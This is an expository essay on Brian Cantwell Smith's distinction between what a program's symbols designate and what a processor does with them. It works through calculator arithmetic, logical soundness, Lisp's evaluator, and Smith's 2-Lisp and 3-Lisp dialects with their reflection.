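# Must a system's symbols have a specified meaning before its behaviour can be called correct?

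## Symbols, what they stand for, and what a machine does with them

A pocket calculator takes in symbols and gives back symbols. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the display shows "5". The calculator handles only these symbols and the electrical states that stand in for them, not the numbers themselves. But to check whether it got the sum right, we ask whether two and three make five, which is a fact about numbers that was true before anyone built a calculator.

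Logic, the philosophy of language and computer science all study the relation between what a machine does with its symbols and what those symbols stand for. Their vocabularies conflict, so a few terms need clarifying first.

People usually notice the step from marks to numbers only when a calculator gives a wrong answer. *The Secret Life of Numbers* (2006) describes an experiment anyone can repeat, in which you enter 10, press the square-root key 33 times, and then press the squaring key 33 times. Squaring undoes the square root, so the display should return to 10, but it shows about 5.57. The calculator keeps only a limited number of digits, and each squaring roughly doubles the relative error, so 33 squarings multiply it by more than eight billion. A technician could check every circuit and find it working as its makers intended, but the answer would still be wrong because the correct answer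 is 10.

Coding Horror's *Why Do Computers Suck at Math?* reports that Excel 2007 displayed the product of 850 and 77.1 as 100,000 instead of 65,535. The engineers who rebuilt the arithmetic of the Android 6.0 calculator judged its results against the correct numerical values rather than the behaviour of earlier calculators. *Small-data computing* (2017) explains how they replaced the usual fixed precision with a method that guarantees fully accurate results.

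### Numerals and numbers

To use a word is to talk about what it stands for, while to mention it is to talk about the word itself. A bachelor is unmarried, but "bachelor" has eight letters, and the quotation marks show that the second clause is about the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* cites Donald Davidson, who recalled that his teachers introduced quotation marks with a "stern sermon on the sin of confusing the use and mention of expressions". In ordinary writing, people often leave the marks out, and readers supply them without thinking. Simon Fraser University's *use and mention* points out that even John Stuart Mill omitted them in a sentence about the word "virtuous".

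A numeral is a symbol, and a number is what it stands for. The number twelve is even and has no digits, whereas the numeral "12" has two digits and is neither even nor odd. "12", "XII" and the binary "1100" are three numerals for the same number. A symbol's relation to the thing it stands for is called designation.

In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1984) called numerals and numbers "isomorphic but not identical". Isomorphic means that they match piece for piece. Each decimal numeral has its number, each whole number has its numeral, and operations on numerals mirror operations on numbers, so confusing the two rarely causes trouble. Smith's own example is a person who types (SQRT 2.0) at a computer, asking for the square root of two, and gets back something like 1.414. The whole exchange consists of expressions, and the person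 has to infer that numbers are involved. Most people would call 1.414 a good answer, even though multiplying it by itself gives 1.999396. In doing so, they are comparing what the expression stands for with a number that no display could show in full.

### Interpreters and interpretation functions

Smith calls the items inside a machine that it works on "structures". These are numerals, lists and pieces of program. The processor is the part that acts on them. A processor for addition can be very simple. It needs only a table with an entry for each pair of digits and a rule for carrying, and it can then add numerals of any length by looking up one column after another. A clerk who had never heard of numbers could do the same with that table and rule.

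Now change one entry in the table, so that "2" and "3" give "6". The machine runs as smoothly as before. To find the fault one needs something that is not in the machine, namely a statement of what the numerals stand for. For decimal numerals it goes like this:

- each digit from "0" to "9" stands for one of the numbers from zero to nine;
- a numeral with a further digit written after it stands for ten times what the numeral stood for, plus what the digit stands for;
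- two numerals with "+" between them stand for the sum of what each stands for.

These three lines define an interpretation function, which maps symbols to what they designate. Under this function, "2 + 3" and "5" both designate five, and "6" does not. The function is a piece of theory and is never run. It covers infinitely many numerals, and its values are numbers themselves, which no machine can print.

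Whether a calculator is working correctly can depend on what its symbols mean. Suppose a calculator shows "10" when someone enters "1 + 1". With the same circuits and keystrokes, it is faulty if the numerals are decimal but right if they are binary, because "10" in binary stands for two.

Logicians call the mapping from symbols to what they stand for an interpretation, and programmers call the mechanism that processes the symbols an interpreter. Smith (1982), in his doctoral thesis *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, thought this overlap "almost a great joke". When the interpreter of Lisp, the main programming language of AI research at the time, receives (+ 2 3), it returns 5 without using the fact that the numeral 2 denotes the number two. The interpreter is the one ingredient of the system that does no interpreting in the logician's sense. So Smith called the mechanism the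 processor and kept "interpretation" for the mapping.

Smith also held that the mapping is what makes a machine a computer. *Linguistic and Computational Semantics*, his conference paper from the same year, contrasts a calculator with a car. People explain a calculator by saying that this part divides and that part represents the sum, which takes the parts to stand for operations and numbers. They explain a car by forces, heat and combustion, without taking any part to stand for anything. Smith agreed that a physicist could describe the calculator by voltages alone, but he replied in his thesis that "computational" describes a way of explaining a thing rather than the thing itself. He admitted in the paper that this position was problematic and that he could not defend it there. What follows requires only a weaker claim than his about what a computer is, namely that people attach meanings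 to the structures of many machines, and that the processors in those machines react only to the structures' shapes.

### Logic as the model case

Logic had separated the two accounts before programming languages existed, and Smith took logic as his model. Shapiro (2018) describes a logic as typically consisting of a language together with a deductive system, a semantics, or both. The deductive system records which arguments are valid, and the semantics records meanings, or the conditions under which sentences are true.

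The rules of a deductive system refer only to the shapes of formulas. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets a person who has the formulas P and P ⊃ Q write down Q. Logicians read ⊃ as "if … then", but a person can apply the rule without knowing what P, Q or ⊃ means. If a chain of such steps leads from a set of premises X to a formula Y, then Y is derivable from X, which logicians write X ⊢ Y.

The semantics makes no mention of rules. In the simplest logic, a model is just an assignment of "true" or "false" to each letter, and a table settles the compound formula:

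| P | Q | P ⊃ Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

In richer logics, models specify a set of objects and which predicates hold of which objects, but the same idea applies. A set of premises X entails Y, written X ⊨ Y, when Y is true in every model in which all of X is true. This is a precise version of the ordinary notion of following from, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes as the conclusion having to be true if all the premises were.

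We can use both accounts to test a rule such as modus ponens, which infers Q from P and P ⊃ Q. Only the first row of the table makes both premises true, and Q is also true in that row. The rule therefore never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so logicians call it sound.

A different rule might let a person who has Q and P ⊃ Q write down P. As an instruction about shapes, it is as definite as modus ponens, and a program could apply it just as fast. But in the third row, Q and P ⊃ Q are true and P is false. For example, the rule lets someone conclude that it is January from the premises that the month has 31 days and that if it is January, the month has 31 days. In March both premises are true and the conclusion is false, and one such case is enough to make the rule invalid.

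Soundness concerns whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not whether the premises are true. In Smith's example, "all months have 30 days" and "February is a month" imply that February has 30 days. The conclusion is false because the first premise is false, but there is nothing wrong with the inference, since the conclusion holds in every model where both premises hold.

The proof extends from single steps to whole derivations. A derivation is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either a premise or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. If modus ponens is the only rule, every line is true in any model that makes all the premises true. The first line is a premise, so it is true. If all the lines up to some point are true, the next line is either a premise or follows by modus ponens from two true lines, so it is true too. With more rules, one checks each of them in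 the same way. The converse property is completeness, which means that the rules can derive whatever the premises entail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* informally describes soundness as not having too many deductions and completeness as having enough. Classical first-order logic has both properties.

A logician who had the rules but no semantics could still prove some things, for example that modus ponens never leads from P alone to Q. But she could not prove the rules sound, because soundness would be undefined. Nor could she object that the January rule leads from truth to falsehood, because neither truth nor falsehood appears in the rules. Smith calls a derivability relation without a semantics "empty".

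Building a semantics out of the rules would not help her either. If "Y follows from X" meant that the rules lead from X to Y, every system would be sound by definition, including the one with the January rule. Smith therefore insisted that entailment be definable from the sentences and their interpretation alone, without reference to derivability or any machinery that carries out derivations. A proof of soundness is worth having because entailment and derivability are defined separately and might have differed.

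The semantics is itself open to argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence*, asking whether a deductive system is correct brings in rival theories of valid inference (classical, relevance, intuitionistic and free), whose defenders disagree about which principles are valid. Some philosophers would also let the rules fix the meanings, much as procedural theories of meaning do for machines. Logic shows what having a standard looks like and how a proof can connect that standard to rules that never mention it, but it does not show that everyone must accept the same standard.

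### Where the question came from

Smith was born in Montreal in 1950 and died in 2025. According to the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam*, he began his career in programming and moved steadily towards philosophy. He submitted his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1982, then worked at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where he became principal scientist, and later held chairs at Indiana, Duke and Toronto. MIT Press published his last book, *Computational Reflections*, in May 2026, and describes it as a critique of a theory of computing that deals with mechanism and almost completely ignores meaning. Smith had already made that complaint in his thesis.

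Smith came to the problem in the summer of 1976 at PARC, while working with KRL, a language for representing knowledge that Daniel Bobrow and Terry Winograd had designed. To learn it, he began describing KRL in KRL, so he had to both use the language and mention it. He gave up the exercise, but Henry Thompson (2024), in the *Foreword* to Smith's last book, quotes Bobrow and Winograd as saying that the sketch made them much more aware of where their language was inconsistent and irregular. Smith kept the idea of a system that runs in accordance with descriptions of itself, and he worked it out for Lisp in his thesis.

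A calculator's numerals stand for numbers, which are never inside the machine, so the processor cannot return a number by mistake. But in a language that describes itself, one structure stands for another, and both are in memory. The processor can return either, so somebody has to specify which one it should return.

Smith had a version of his Lisp dialect working within a few weeks of starting on it in 1981, then spent the rest of the year explaining in plain English why it was the way it was. He wrote that the theory of what its structures designate had been tacit, as one might expect, since an implementation encodes only what the processor does with them. His thesis writes Φ for what a structure designates and Ψ for what the processor does with it. He concluded that the theory had to come from outside the implementation, and that without it nobody could say whether a processor was right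 or wrong. The question is whether someone who says that a machine treats its symbols correctly must already have an account of what the symbols stand for, one that does not come from watching how the machine treats them.

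## Two separate facts about every expression

When someone types (+ 2 3) at a Lisp system, the system reads the characters and builds a structure in memory. The processor works on that structure, not on the characters. Smith therefore built his framework on three domains: the notation that people read and write, the structures inside the machine, and the world that the structures are about. He included numbers and functions in the world, along with cars and caviar. For humans, he took the three domains to be language, mind and world.

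### Three relations and six things

Three relations connect the domains. Θ (theta) maps a piece of notation to the structure it produces inside the machine, which Smith calls internalisation. Φ (phi) maps a structure to what it designates, which he also calls its declarative import. Ψ (psi) maps a structure to what the processor returns or does when given that structure, which he calls its procedural consequence. He chose Φ and Ψ as reminders of philosophy, which studies how symbols relate to the world, and psychology, which studies how they relate to one another inside the head.

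Θ is usually the least interesting of the three, but it is a separate step. In Lisp, (RPLACA '(A . B) 'C) replaces the first half of the pair (A . B) with C. The pair in memory changes, but the eleventh character of the expression on the screen is still an A. Internalisation also doesn't give anything a meaning, since it only leads from one set of symbols to another. According to Smith, the philosopher David Lewis called theories that only translate English into an internal code "markerese semantics", and denied that they were semantics at all. The printed name "T. S. Eliot" may produce a token in a reader's mind, but someone still has to say that the token stands for the poet. In Smith's notation, Φ(Θ("T. S. Eliot")) is T. S. Eliot, the man.

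Processing takes time, so his full diagram has a before and an after, with six places to fill:

| | Before processing | After processing |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | n1: "(+ 2 3)", as typed | n2: "5", as displayed |
| Structure | s1: a list in memory | s2: the numeral 5 |
| Designated thing | d1: the number five | d2: the number five |

Θ maps notation to structure, Φ maps structure to the thing it designates, and Ψ maps one structure, s1, to another, s2. The system turns what a person types (n1) into what the person sees (n2) by internalising it, processing the result, and then reversing the internalisation, so n2 = Θ⁻¹(Ψ(Θ(n1))). Lisp programmers know this as the read-eval-print loop. The formula omits Φ because the machine runs without using it.

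Some of the six places may hold the same thing, and Smith names three such cases:

- A structure is self-referential if d1 = s1, so that it stands for itself, as the English phrase "this phrase" does.
- Ψ dereferences a structure if s2 = d1, so that the processor returns the very thing the structure stands for. In Lisp, 'A designates the structure A, and the processor returns A.
- Ψ is designation-preserving at a structure if d1 = d2. The list (+ 2 3) and the numeral 5 differ, but both designate five.

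A machine can dereference an expression only if the thing it designates is inside the machine. This is true of the structure A but not of the number five. The cases are easy to confuse. For example, a Lisp numeral returns itself, so s2 = s1, but it doesn't refer to itself, because it stands for a number, not a numeral.

### Logic, the lambda calculus and Lisp

In logic the top two rows of the table merge, since logicians rarely distinguish a written formula from the formula their rules operate on. Φ takes a sentence to the set of possible situations in which it is true, and Ψ is derivability. With these choices, Smith can put soundness and completeness into a single line:

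Ψ(s1, s2) ≡ [d1 ⊆ d2]

The line means that s2 is derivable from s1 exactly when s2 is true in every situation where s1 is true. Suppose s1 is "it is raining and it is cold" and s2 is "it is raining". Every situation where it is raining and cold is one where it is raining, and the rules of logic allow s2 to be derived from s1. Here d2 is larger than d1, so a sound rule need not preserve designation exactly. Ψ is also a looser relation in logic than in a computer. Infinitely many sentences are derivable from any one sentence, and the rules do not determine which one to derive, whereas a Lisp processor has to return a particular structure.

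The lambda calculus, a notation for functions that the logician Alonzo Church invented, comes closer to a computer. The expression λG.G designates the function that gives back whatever it receives. Writing one expression before another applies a function to an argument. Ψ consists of two kinds of step: renaming a variable, and putting an argument in place of a variable. Smith's thesis works through this example:

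1. (λZ. ((λY. (λZ. Y Z)) Z)) (λG. G)
2. (λZ. ((λY. (λW. Y W)) Z)) (λG. G), after renaming the inner Z as W
3. (λZ. (λW. Z W)) (λG. G), after putting Z for Y
4. λW. ((λG. G) W), after putting λG. G for Z
5. λW. W, after putting W for G

Without the renaming, the third line would have contained λZ. Z Z, which treats two different variables as one. No further replacement applies to the last line. On the standard interpretation, all five lines designate the same function, so every step preserves designation. The function is an infinite object that pairs each possible input with itself, so no sequence of steps on paper or in a machine can end with the function itself, only with a shorter expression for it.

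Lisp has an entry in all three rows. Θ builds lists out of typed characters, and Ψ is the function that Lisp's evaluator computes. No Lisp manual supplied Φ, so Smith specified it himself. Numerals designate numbers, the symbols T and NIL designate truth and falsity, and a quoted expression designates the structure after the quotation mark. Smith described this as an empirical claim about how programmers understand the language, which nobody could settle by pointing to an implementation. The steps of the lambda calculus always preserve designation, but Lisp's evaluator sometimes dereferences instead.

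### An expression that changes its own context

So far it looks possible to write out Φ and Ψ separately and then compare them. Smith's own example shows that for Lisp this is too simple:

(+ 1 (PROG (SETQ A 2) A))

PROG, as he uses it here, carries out several steps in order and hands back the result of the last one. SETQ gives a variable a new binding, which is the structure that the variable currently has as its value. Suppose that A starts out with the binding 10. The processor then goes through the expression as follows:

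| Part | Returns | Designates | A's binding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | numeral 1 | one | 10 |
| (SETQ A 2) | a result that PROG discards | – | 2 |
| A | numeral 2 | two | 2 |
| (PROG (SETQ A 2) A) | numeral 2 | two | 2 |
| the whole expression | numeral 3 | three | 2 |

The whole expression designates the number three, returns the numeral 3, and leaves A with the binding 2, which are three different facts. Someone who worked out the designation from the initial bindings would wrongly take A to stand for ten and the whole expression for eleven, because what the second A designates depends on what the processor has just done with its neighbour. *Computational Semantics*, a draft section of the manual for Smith's dialect 3-Lisp, calls this method "hopeless (to say nothing of false)" for a similar expression.

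Even the order of the terms in a sum can matter. If A is 10 and the processor works from left to right, (+ A (PROG (SETQ A 2) A)) designates 12. If the terms are swapped, the expression designates 4.

The thesis considers several ways out. One could design a language without such side effects, or decline to say what expressions containing them designate, but Smith called declining "an admission of defeat". He chose to define a single larger function, Σ (sigma), which he called the general significance function. In outline:

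Σ(structure, context) = ⟨result, designation, new context⟩

The input context has three parts. The environment records the binding of each variable, the field holds all the structures in memory, and the continuation represents what remains to be done with the result. The output consists of the result, the designation, and the environment and field as they stand after processing. The first item is Ψ, in the narrow sense of the structure returned, and the second is Φ. Σ processes the parts of a compound expression in order, each in the context left by the previous one.

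Σ computes an expression's designation without using its result. For the sum above, it applies the addition function to the numbers one and two, which gives the number three. It separately follows how the processor treats the numerals 1 and 2, which gives the numeral 3. The two calculations share a context, but that doesn't guarantee that their answers fit together. A faulty processor might return a numeral that designates something other than three.

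The dependence is also one-way, since processing an expression can change what later expressions designate, but what an expression designates never changes what the processor does. Smith therefore saw no need for a second large function for designation, which would have repeated most of the work of the first. He accepted the consequence that in a language with side effects, any successful definition of Φ has to do the work of Ψ somewhere, which bears on how independent Φ is.

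Smith thought natural languages had the same feature. His example was "If by 'flustrated' you mean what I think, then she was certainly flustrated." The opening clause affects how the hearer understands "flustrated" but doesn't describe the woman. The rest of the sentence then uses the word in that sense, much as SETQ prepares for the A that follows it.

### Programs as descriptions and as ingredients

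The framework leaves unclear what a program designates. Smith saw two ways to connect a program b to the computational process c that results when b runs.

A program can be seen as a description, a text outside the process that describes what the process is to be, so that Φ(Θ(b)) = c. The same equation holds for a specification, which describes behaviour without being run. Unlike a specification, a program must also help cause the process it describes.

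A program can also be viewed as an ingredient that sits in memory with everything else. The processor works on it to produce behaviour, so that Ψ(Θ(b)) = c. Smith thought this view was closer to how one has to analyse Lisp, where a program is itself a list that other programs can inspect and alter.

He wrote that one would seem to have to reconcile the two equations, doubted that anyone could, and left the matter for future work. He did not spell out the obstacle, but if both equations hold, what a program designates is the same as what processing it yields, and the framework exists to distinguish the two. For example, (+ 2 3) designates the number five and yields the numeral 5. A defender of the descriptive view could reply that (+ 2 3) designates an act of adding, not the number five, but then Φ would no longer be the relation that makes 5 a good answer and 6 a bad one.

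The 1982 conference paper gives a partial answer about the terms inside a program. In a system that handles a company's finances, the data structures designate people and sums of money, and the terms in the program designate those data structures. For example, a line of code that fetches an employee's salary is about a record in memory, and the record is about the employee. Smith suggested that this might be why people confuse operating on something with referring to it, since the things a program refers to are often structures the processor can operate on.

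The division between program and data is less firm than it looks. In *Computational Reflections*, Smith imagines a memory in which people call one part the program and another part the data. Changing either part may change what the machine does. People describe one change as running the same program on different data and the other as running a different program on the same data, but nothing in the bit patterns justifies the distinction.

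### Why a Lisp program cannot say that x is 3

An expression can designate something without claiming anything. A Lisp programmer can set the variable x to 3 or ask whether it is 3, but cannot state that it is 3. Lisp expressions lack what Smith calls assertional force. In his view, every programming language of the time lacked it except Prolog, which is based on logic, though he added that researchers were actively studying database models, specification languages and others with an explicit declarative character.

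His thesis illustrates the point with ATOM, which tests whether a structure is one of Lisp's indivisible symbols. (ATOM 'A) designates truth, and (ATOM '(A B C)) designates falsity. Both are valid Lisp, and either can be stored in memory without anyone claiming that A or the list is an atom. (EQUAL T (ATOM 'A)) is likewise an expression that could designate truth or falsity, not a claim that the test comes out true. Smith concluded that a Lisp with assertional force would be a new architecture and should no longer be called Lisp.

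Assignment is the construct that most resembles a statement, and many languages write it with an equals sign. In *Computational Reflections*, Smith gives the example of an instruction that sets x to the average of x and y. If x is 2 and y is 10, the instruction changes x to 6. It makes no claim, so it isn't a false statement that 2 equals 6.

Declarations are a harder case for Smith's claim that programmers can say nothing in these languages. In Algol, a line such as "integer x" looks very much like a statement that x will always have an integer as its value, and a compiler can reject a program that breaks it. Smith discusses such a line only as a puzzle about what x refers to. One could call it an instruction to the compiler, and his claim depends on that reading or a similar one.

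### Why he wanted both accounts

When Smith was writing, people spoke of procedural and declarative semantics as competitors, and researchers who built knowledge representation systems tended to side with one. Some encoded their facts in logic and cared mainly about Φ. Others cared about what a system did with its structures, and rejected logic because knowing which conclusions can be derived gives little guidance on which to draw next. The designers of KRL, a language Smith had worked on at PARC, denied that one could give its structures a meaning apart from the procedures that used them. The developers of KL-ONE, a language for networks of concepts, seemed to expect a purely declarative account.

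Smith endorsed a procedural semantics but denied that it removed the need for a declarative one. He wrote that the two are "two pieces of a total story; they are not alternatives". He thought it a little far-fetched to call Ψ semantics, but saw no need to argue over the word.

Small examples support his claim. We cannot predict what a processor will return for (+ 2 3) just from knowing that it designates five, because 5, (+ 4 1) and (+ 2 3) itself all designate five. Nor does the result determine the designation, as the decimal and binary readings of "10" showed. (PROG (SETQ A 2) 3) has the same designation and result as a bare 3, but it leaves the machine in a different state.

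People who confuse the two facts make recognisable mistakes. The logician Richard Montague assigned infinite functions to English words as their meanings, and some critics objected that such functions are too big to fit in a person's head. Smith replied that a mind would need only expressions that designate the functions, and those can be a few short formulae.

Smith himself stated a limit to the necessity he claimed, which is that one can give a complete account of Lisp's Ψ without mentioning Φ. Someone who wants to predict what the machine will do next therefore does not need designation. Smith wanted to ask how the function that a processor computes relates to what its structures designate, a question computer scientists did not usually ask.

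## Lisp's evaluator judged by what its expressions designate

Smith asked this question about Lisp's evaluator. He found that it follows one rule for expressions that designate structures and another for expressions that designate anything else, and he built a new dialect to remove this difference.

### How Lisp evaluates an expression

Lisp has three kinds of structure: numerals, atoms and pairs. An atom is an indivisible symbol such as A or +, and most atoms name variables. A pair such as (A . B) joins two structures, and the operation CAR returns the first. Lists are chains of pairs, so (+ 2 3) is a pair whose first half is + and whose second half is the list (2 3). The same list can be an instruction to add two numbers or three items for another program to take apart.

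A programmer writes QUOTE in front of a structure to talk about it instead of using it. (QUOTE A), usually shortened to 'A, stands for the atom A, and '(+ 2 3) stands for the list of three items, not the number five.

Lisp's processor is called EVAL. In outline, it works as follows:

- given a numeral, T or NIL, it returns the same structure;
- given any other atom, it returns the atom's current binding;
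- given a quoted structure, it returns the structure without the quotation;
- given most other lists, it processes each item after the first, then hands the results to the procedure that the first item names.

The next table compares what EVAL returns for five expressions with what Smith took programmers to mean by them.

| Expression S | Designates, Φ(S) | Returns, Ψ(S) | Does it designate a structure? |
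|---|---|---|---|
| (+ 2 3) | the number five | the numeral 5 | no |
| (CAR '(A . B)) | the atom A | the atom A | yes |
| 'A | the atom A | the atom A | yes |
| T | truth | the atom T | no |
| 3 | the number three | the numeral 3 | no |

In the two "yes" rows, EVAL dereferences, which means that it returns the very thing that the expression designates. In the other three it can't, so it returns a structure that designates the same thing. The rows fit equation 1, which Smith stated for every structure S:

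> If Φ(S) is itself a structure, then Ψ(S) = Φ(S). Otherwise, Φ(Ψ(S)) = Φ(S).  (1)

Smith called this policy "De-reference If You Can" and claimed that every Lisp followed it, including Scheme, a small and comparatively tidy dialect. The second clause doesn't fully determine the result, since a processor that returned (+ 2 3) unchanged would also satisfy it.

Under this policy, a result doesn't show what the original expression designated. Both 3 and '3 return the numeral 3, although 3 designates a number and '3 designates a numeral. Recovering the designation requires knowing which clause applied, and Smith pointed out in his thesis that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary expression designates a structure.

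### A sum with a numeral in it

Smith's example of the resulting fault is (+ 1 '2). EVAL processes it in three steps:

1. It processes 1, which designates the number one, and gets the numeral 1.
2. It processes '2, which designates the numeral 2, and gets the numeral 2.
3. It hands both numerals to the addition procedure, which returns the numeral 3.

Addition takes numbers, but '2 designates a numeral. The expression is like a request for the sum of one and the word "two". No such sum exists, so on Smith's account the expression designates nothing, yet Smith reported that every existing Lisp returned 3. The mistake happens at step 2, when the processor drops the quotation. From then on, it holds the same structures it would have held for (+ 1 2), so the addition procedure receives the same input in both cases.

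An example in the thesis is harder to excuse than this leniency, which someone might call harmless because it is easy to guess what the programmer wanted. EQ tests whether two things are the same. The number three and the numeral 3 are different things, so (EQ 3 '3) designates falsity. But both arguments return the numeral 3, so EVAL treats them as the same and returns T, which designates truth. This answer is wrong, and it breaks the second clause of equation 1, so the equation can hold only for expressions that don't mix numbers and numerals in this way.

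Smith considered changing the account of designation to fit Lisp's behaviour, so that EQ would compare what its arguments return rather than what they designate. He chose to change Lisp instead, because the account would have needed the same revision for every other procedure. The designation of an expression would then depend on what the processor did with its parts, and the account could no longer show that the processor had done anything wrong.

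The rules of logic and the lambda calculus never dereference. But Lisp has QUOTE, so some of its expressions designate other Lisp structures, and the processor can return those. Smith suspected that Lisp's designers had introduced this fault inadvertently and that nobody had since corrected it.

### Simplifying in every case

A processor can't dereference every expression, but it can always return something that designates the same thing. Smith therefore proposed a single rule for all structures S:

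> Φ(Ψ(S)) = Φ(S), and Ψ(S) is in normal form.  (2)

He called this kind of processing normalisation. The first half of the rule alone would allow a processor to return every expression unchanged, so the second half has to require some simplification.

In the lambda calculus, an expression is in normal form when no further replacement applies to it. Smith could not use this definition because it would have been circular. If "normal form" meant any expression the processor's own rules leave unchanged, any processor that stopped would satisfy the second half of equation 2. A processor with no rules would satisfy it by returning (+ 2 3) unchanged.

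Instead, he set three conditions for a structure to be in normal form:

- It is context-independent, which means that it has the same designation and the same procedural consequence wherever it occurs. A variable fails this condition because its binding can change.
- It is free of side effects, so processing it changes nothing in memory, in the processor's state or in the outside world. (PROG (SETQ A 2) 3) fails because it changes the binding of A.
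- It is stable, so it normalises to itself in every context. (+ 2 3) fails because it normalises to 5.

The numeral 5 meets all three conditions, but the last one still refers to the processor, which leaves a gap. If a programmer puts the addition procedure itself, rather than the variable +, in front of 2 and 3, the resulting expression contains no variables and has no side effects. A processor could therefore return it unchanged and meet all three conditions. Smith closed the gap by also requiring that the type of thing an expression designates determine the type of structure the processor returns. The processor must then return a numeral for any expression that designates a number, however the programmer wrote it.

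The result need not be unique. Each number has exactly one numeral, but no method can decide in general whether two expressions designate the same function. Smith therefore allowed a function to have many normal forms, which he called closures.

### 2-Lisp

Smith built equation 2 into a dialect called 2-Lisp, whose processor is called NORMALISE instead of EVAL. His thesis compares it with 1-Lisp, a simple dialect that he put together to represent existing practice:

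| Expression | 1-Lisp returns | 2-Lisp returns |
|---|---|---|
| (+ 2 3) | 5 | 5 |
| 'A | A | 'A |
| (CAR '(A . B)) | A | 'A |
| (+ 3 '4) | 7 | a type error |

In the last row, '4 normalises to '4 in 2-Lisp, so the addition procedure receives something that designates a numeral when it needs something that designates a number. 2-Lisp stops with a message that it expected a number and found a numeral. It rejects (+ 1 '2) by the same rule.

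Programmers can still move between a symbol and what it designates, but they have to do so explicitly. UP goes from a thing to the structure that designates it, and DOWN goes the other way. Someone who has a quoted numeral and wants to add the number it designates can write (+ 1 (DOWN '2)), which returns 3.

Smith warned against thinking of 2-Lisp as ordinary Lisp with a quotation mark put back at the end. One difference appears when a program processes a result again. In ordinary Lisp, processing ''A returns 'A, processing that returns A, and a third round returns whatever A is bound to, whereas in 2-Lisp ''A returns ''A however many times it is processed. Smith pointed out that 2-Lisp programs that write or inspect other programs, such as debuggers, therefore don't need to keep track of whether an expression has already been processed.

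2-Lisp also reorganises the structures themselves. In ordinary Lisp, a list may stand for a sequence of items or for the application of a function, and NIL is at once an atom, the empty list and the symbol for falsity. Smith wanted the way people write a structure, its type in memory, the way the processor treats it and the type of thing it designates to line up one to one. He called this category alignment. Smith's 1984 paper has seven types of structure:

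| Type | Example | Designates | In normal form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 3 | a number | yes |
| Boolean | $T | a truth value | yes |
| Handle | 'A | a structure | yes |
| Closure | (no convenient written form) | a function | yes |
| Rail | [1 2 3] | a sequence | if its elements are |
| Atom | X | whatever its binding designates | no |
| Pair | (+ . [2 3]) | the value of a function for its arguments | no |

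Pairs now serve only to apply functions, and (+ 2 3) is short for the pair in the last row. The one-to-one match isn't perfect, as Smith admitted, because atoms and pairs can designate things of any type. But some facts that a Lisp manual has to stipulate now follow from the design. For example, $T returns itself because it is already a normal-form name for truth. The identity test also returns $T for [1 2 3] and [1 2 3], because both designate the same sequence of numbers, and $F for [1 2 3] and '[1 2 3], because the first designates a sequence and the second a rail.

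Smith still had to prove that 2-Lisp obeys equation 2. In his thesis, he gives the detailed proof for (+ 2 3) and for CAR, and states that proofs for the other procedures would have a similar structure.

### 3-Lisp and reflection

Smith's larger aim was a language whose programs could examine and alter their own execution, an ability he called reflection. 3-Lisp adds this to 2-Lisp. When a program calls a reflective procedure, 3-Lisp runs that procedure one level up, as part of the processor that is running the program. The procedure receives the unprocessed arguments, the current variable bindings and the continuation. It can use them to inspect the computation or change what happens next.

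Smith's 1984 paper includes a reflective procedure called THREE that only passes '3 to the continuation, so (+ 11 (THREE)) returns 14. The procedure passes '3 rather than 3 because code at the processor's level deals with the program's structures, and '3 designates the numeral that the program will receive. If the processor removed quotation marks automatically, as EVAL does, a programmer would have to keep putting them back.

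Since the processor is also a 3-Lisp program, another copy of the processor runs it, and so on without end. In *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, des Rivières (1983) explained how a real machine can manage this. He called a level boring if it runs only the processor's standard code. In an ordinary program, every level above the first is boring, so the machine never has to build those levels. It adds a level only when a program puts its own code there.

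Smith made a stronger claim in his thesis than in his 1984 paper about how much reflection depends on the theory of designation. In the thesis, he called semantic coherence a "necessary prerequisite" for a coherent treatment of reflection. In the paper, he wrote only that adding reflection to an unrepaired Lisp would be more complicated and harder to understand.

### Reflection without the theory

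Daniel Friedman and Mitchell Wand gave reason to doubt the stronger claim in 1984 with *Reification: Reflection without Metaphysics*. They wanted to understand Smith's idea through their own view of semantics, without adopting his philosophical positions. Their language, Brown, has one interpreter and no tower of levels. A Brown program can obtain the expression being processed, the current bindings and the continuation, and can later load them back into the interpreter.

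Jim des Rivières, who worked with Smith at Xerox PARC, wrote a draft reply that August, *Comments on a Draft of "Reification"* (1984). He was responding to an extended summary from February and had not seen the final paper.

Des Rivières compared two nearly identical programs, each of which adds one to the result of a procedure that captures the continuation and passes it 100 in the Brown version or '100 in the 3-Lisp version. Both programs return 101. He told readers not to worry much about the quotation mark, because it concerned levels of designation, which he considered somewhat independent of the levels of processing he was defending.

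His main objection was that Brown isn't reflective in Smith's sense. While a Brown program works on the state it has requested, the interpreter keeps running and builds up more state. Loading the old state back discards the newer state, so a call to a continuation never returns. In 3-Lisp, the reflective code runs on a different level, so no state has to be discarded. If the reflective code returns 100 without calling the continuation, Brown reports an error, while 3-Lisp stops the processor that was running the program and passes 100 to the level above.

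Des Rivières nevertheless conceded that Brown is the better language to program in when the two are compared directly. They can express nearly the same things, and programmers can use Brown without accepting an infinite tower. He also thought that Brown's coarser access to procedures suited the main uses of 3-Lisp better, although 3-Lisp would have had to give up category alignment to adopt it. He defended 3-Lisp as a demonstration of ideas.

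The exchange weakens the stronger claim in the thesis, because Friedman and Wand gave programs access to the state of their interpreter without first repairing evaluation. Anyone who denies that this was real reflection has to rely on des Rivières's argument about levels of processing, which doesn't depend on designation. The weaker claim, that the repair makes reflection easier to understand, is still open. (EQ 3 '3) returns T in ordinary Lisp whether or not reflection is a goal, so neither side's argument bears on it.

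### Does Lisp's usefulness answer the charge?

Lisp had been in use for two decades when Smith finished his thesis, and programmers still use its descendants. Smith granted that evaluation works as a procedure, but he objected to treating it as a single, coherent notion of meaning. In mathematics, the value of an expression is what it designates, so evaluating (+ 2 3) in that sense would mean producing the number five itself, which no computer can do. EVAL returns a numeral for five instead, but given 'A, it returns what the expression designates, the symbol A, and Lisp programmers call both operations evaluation.

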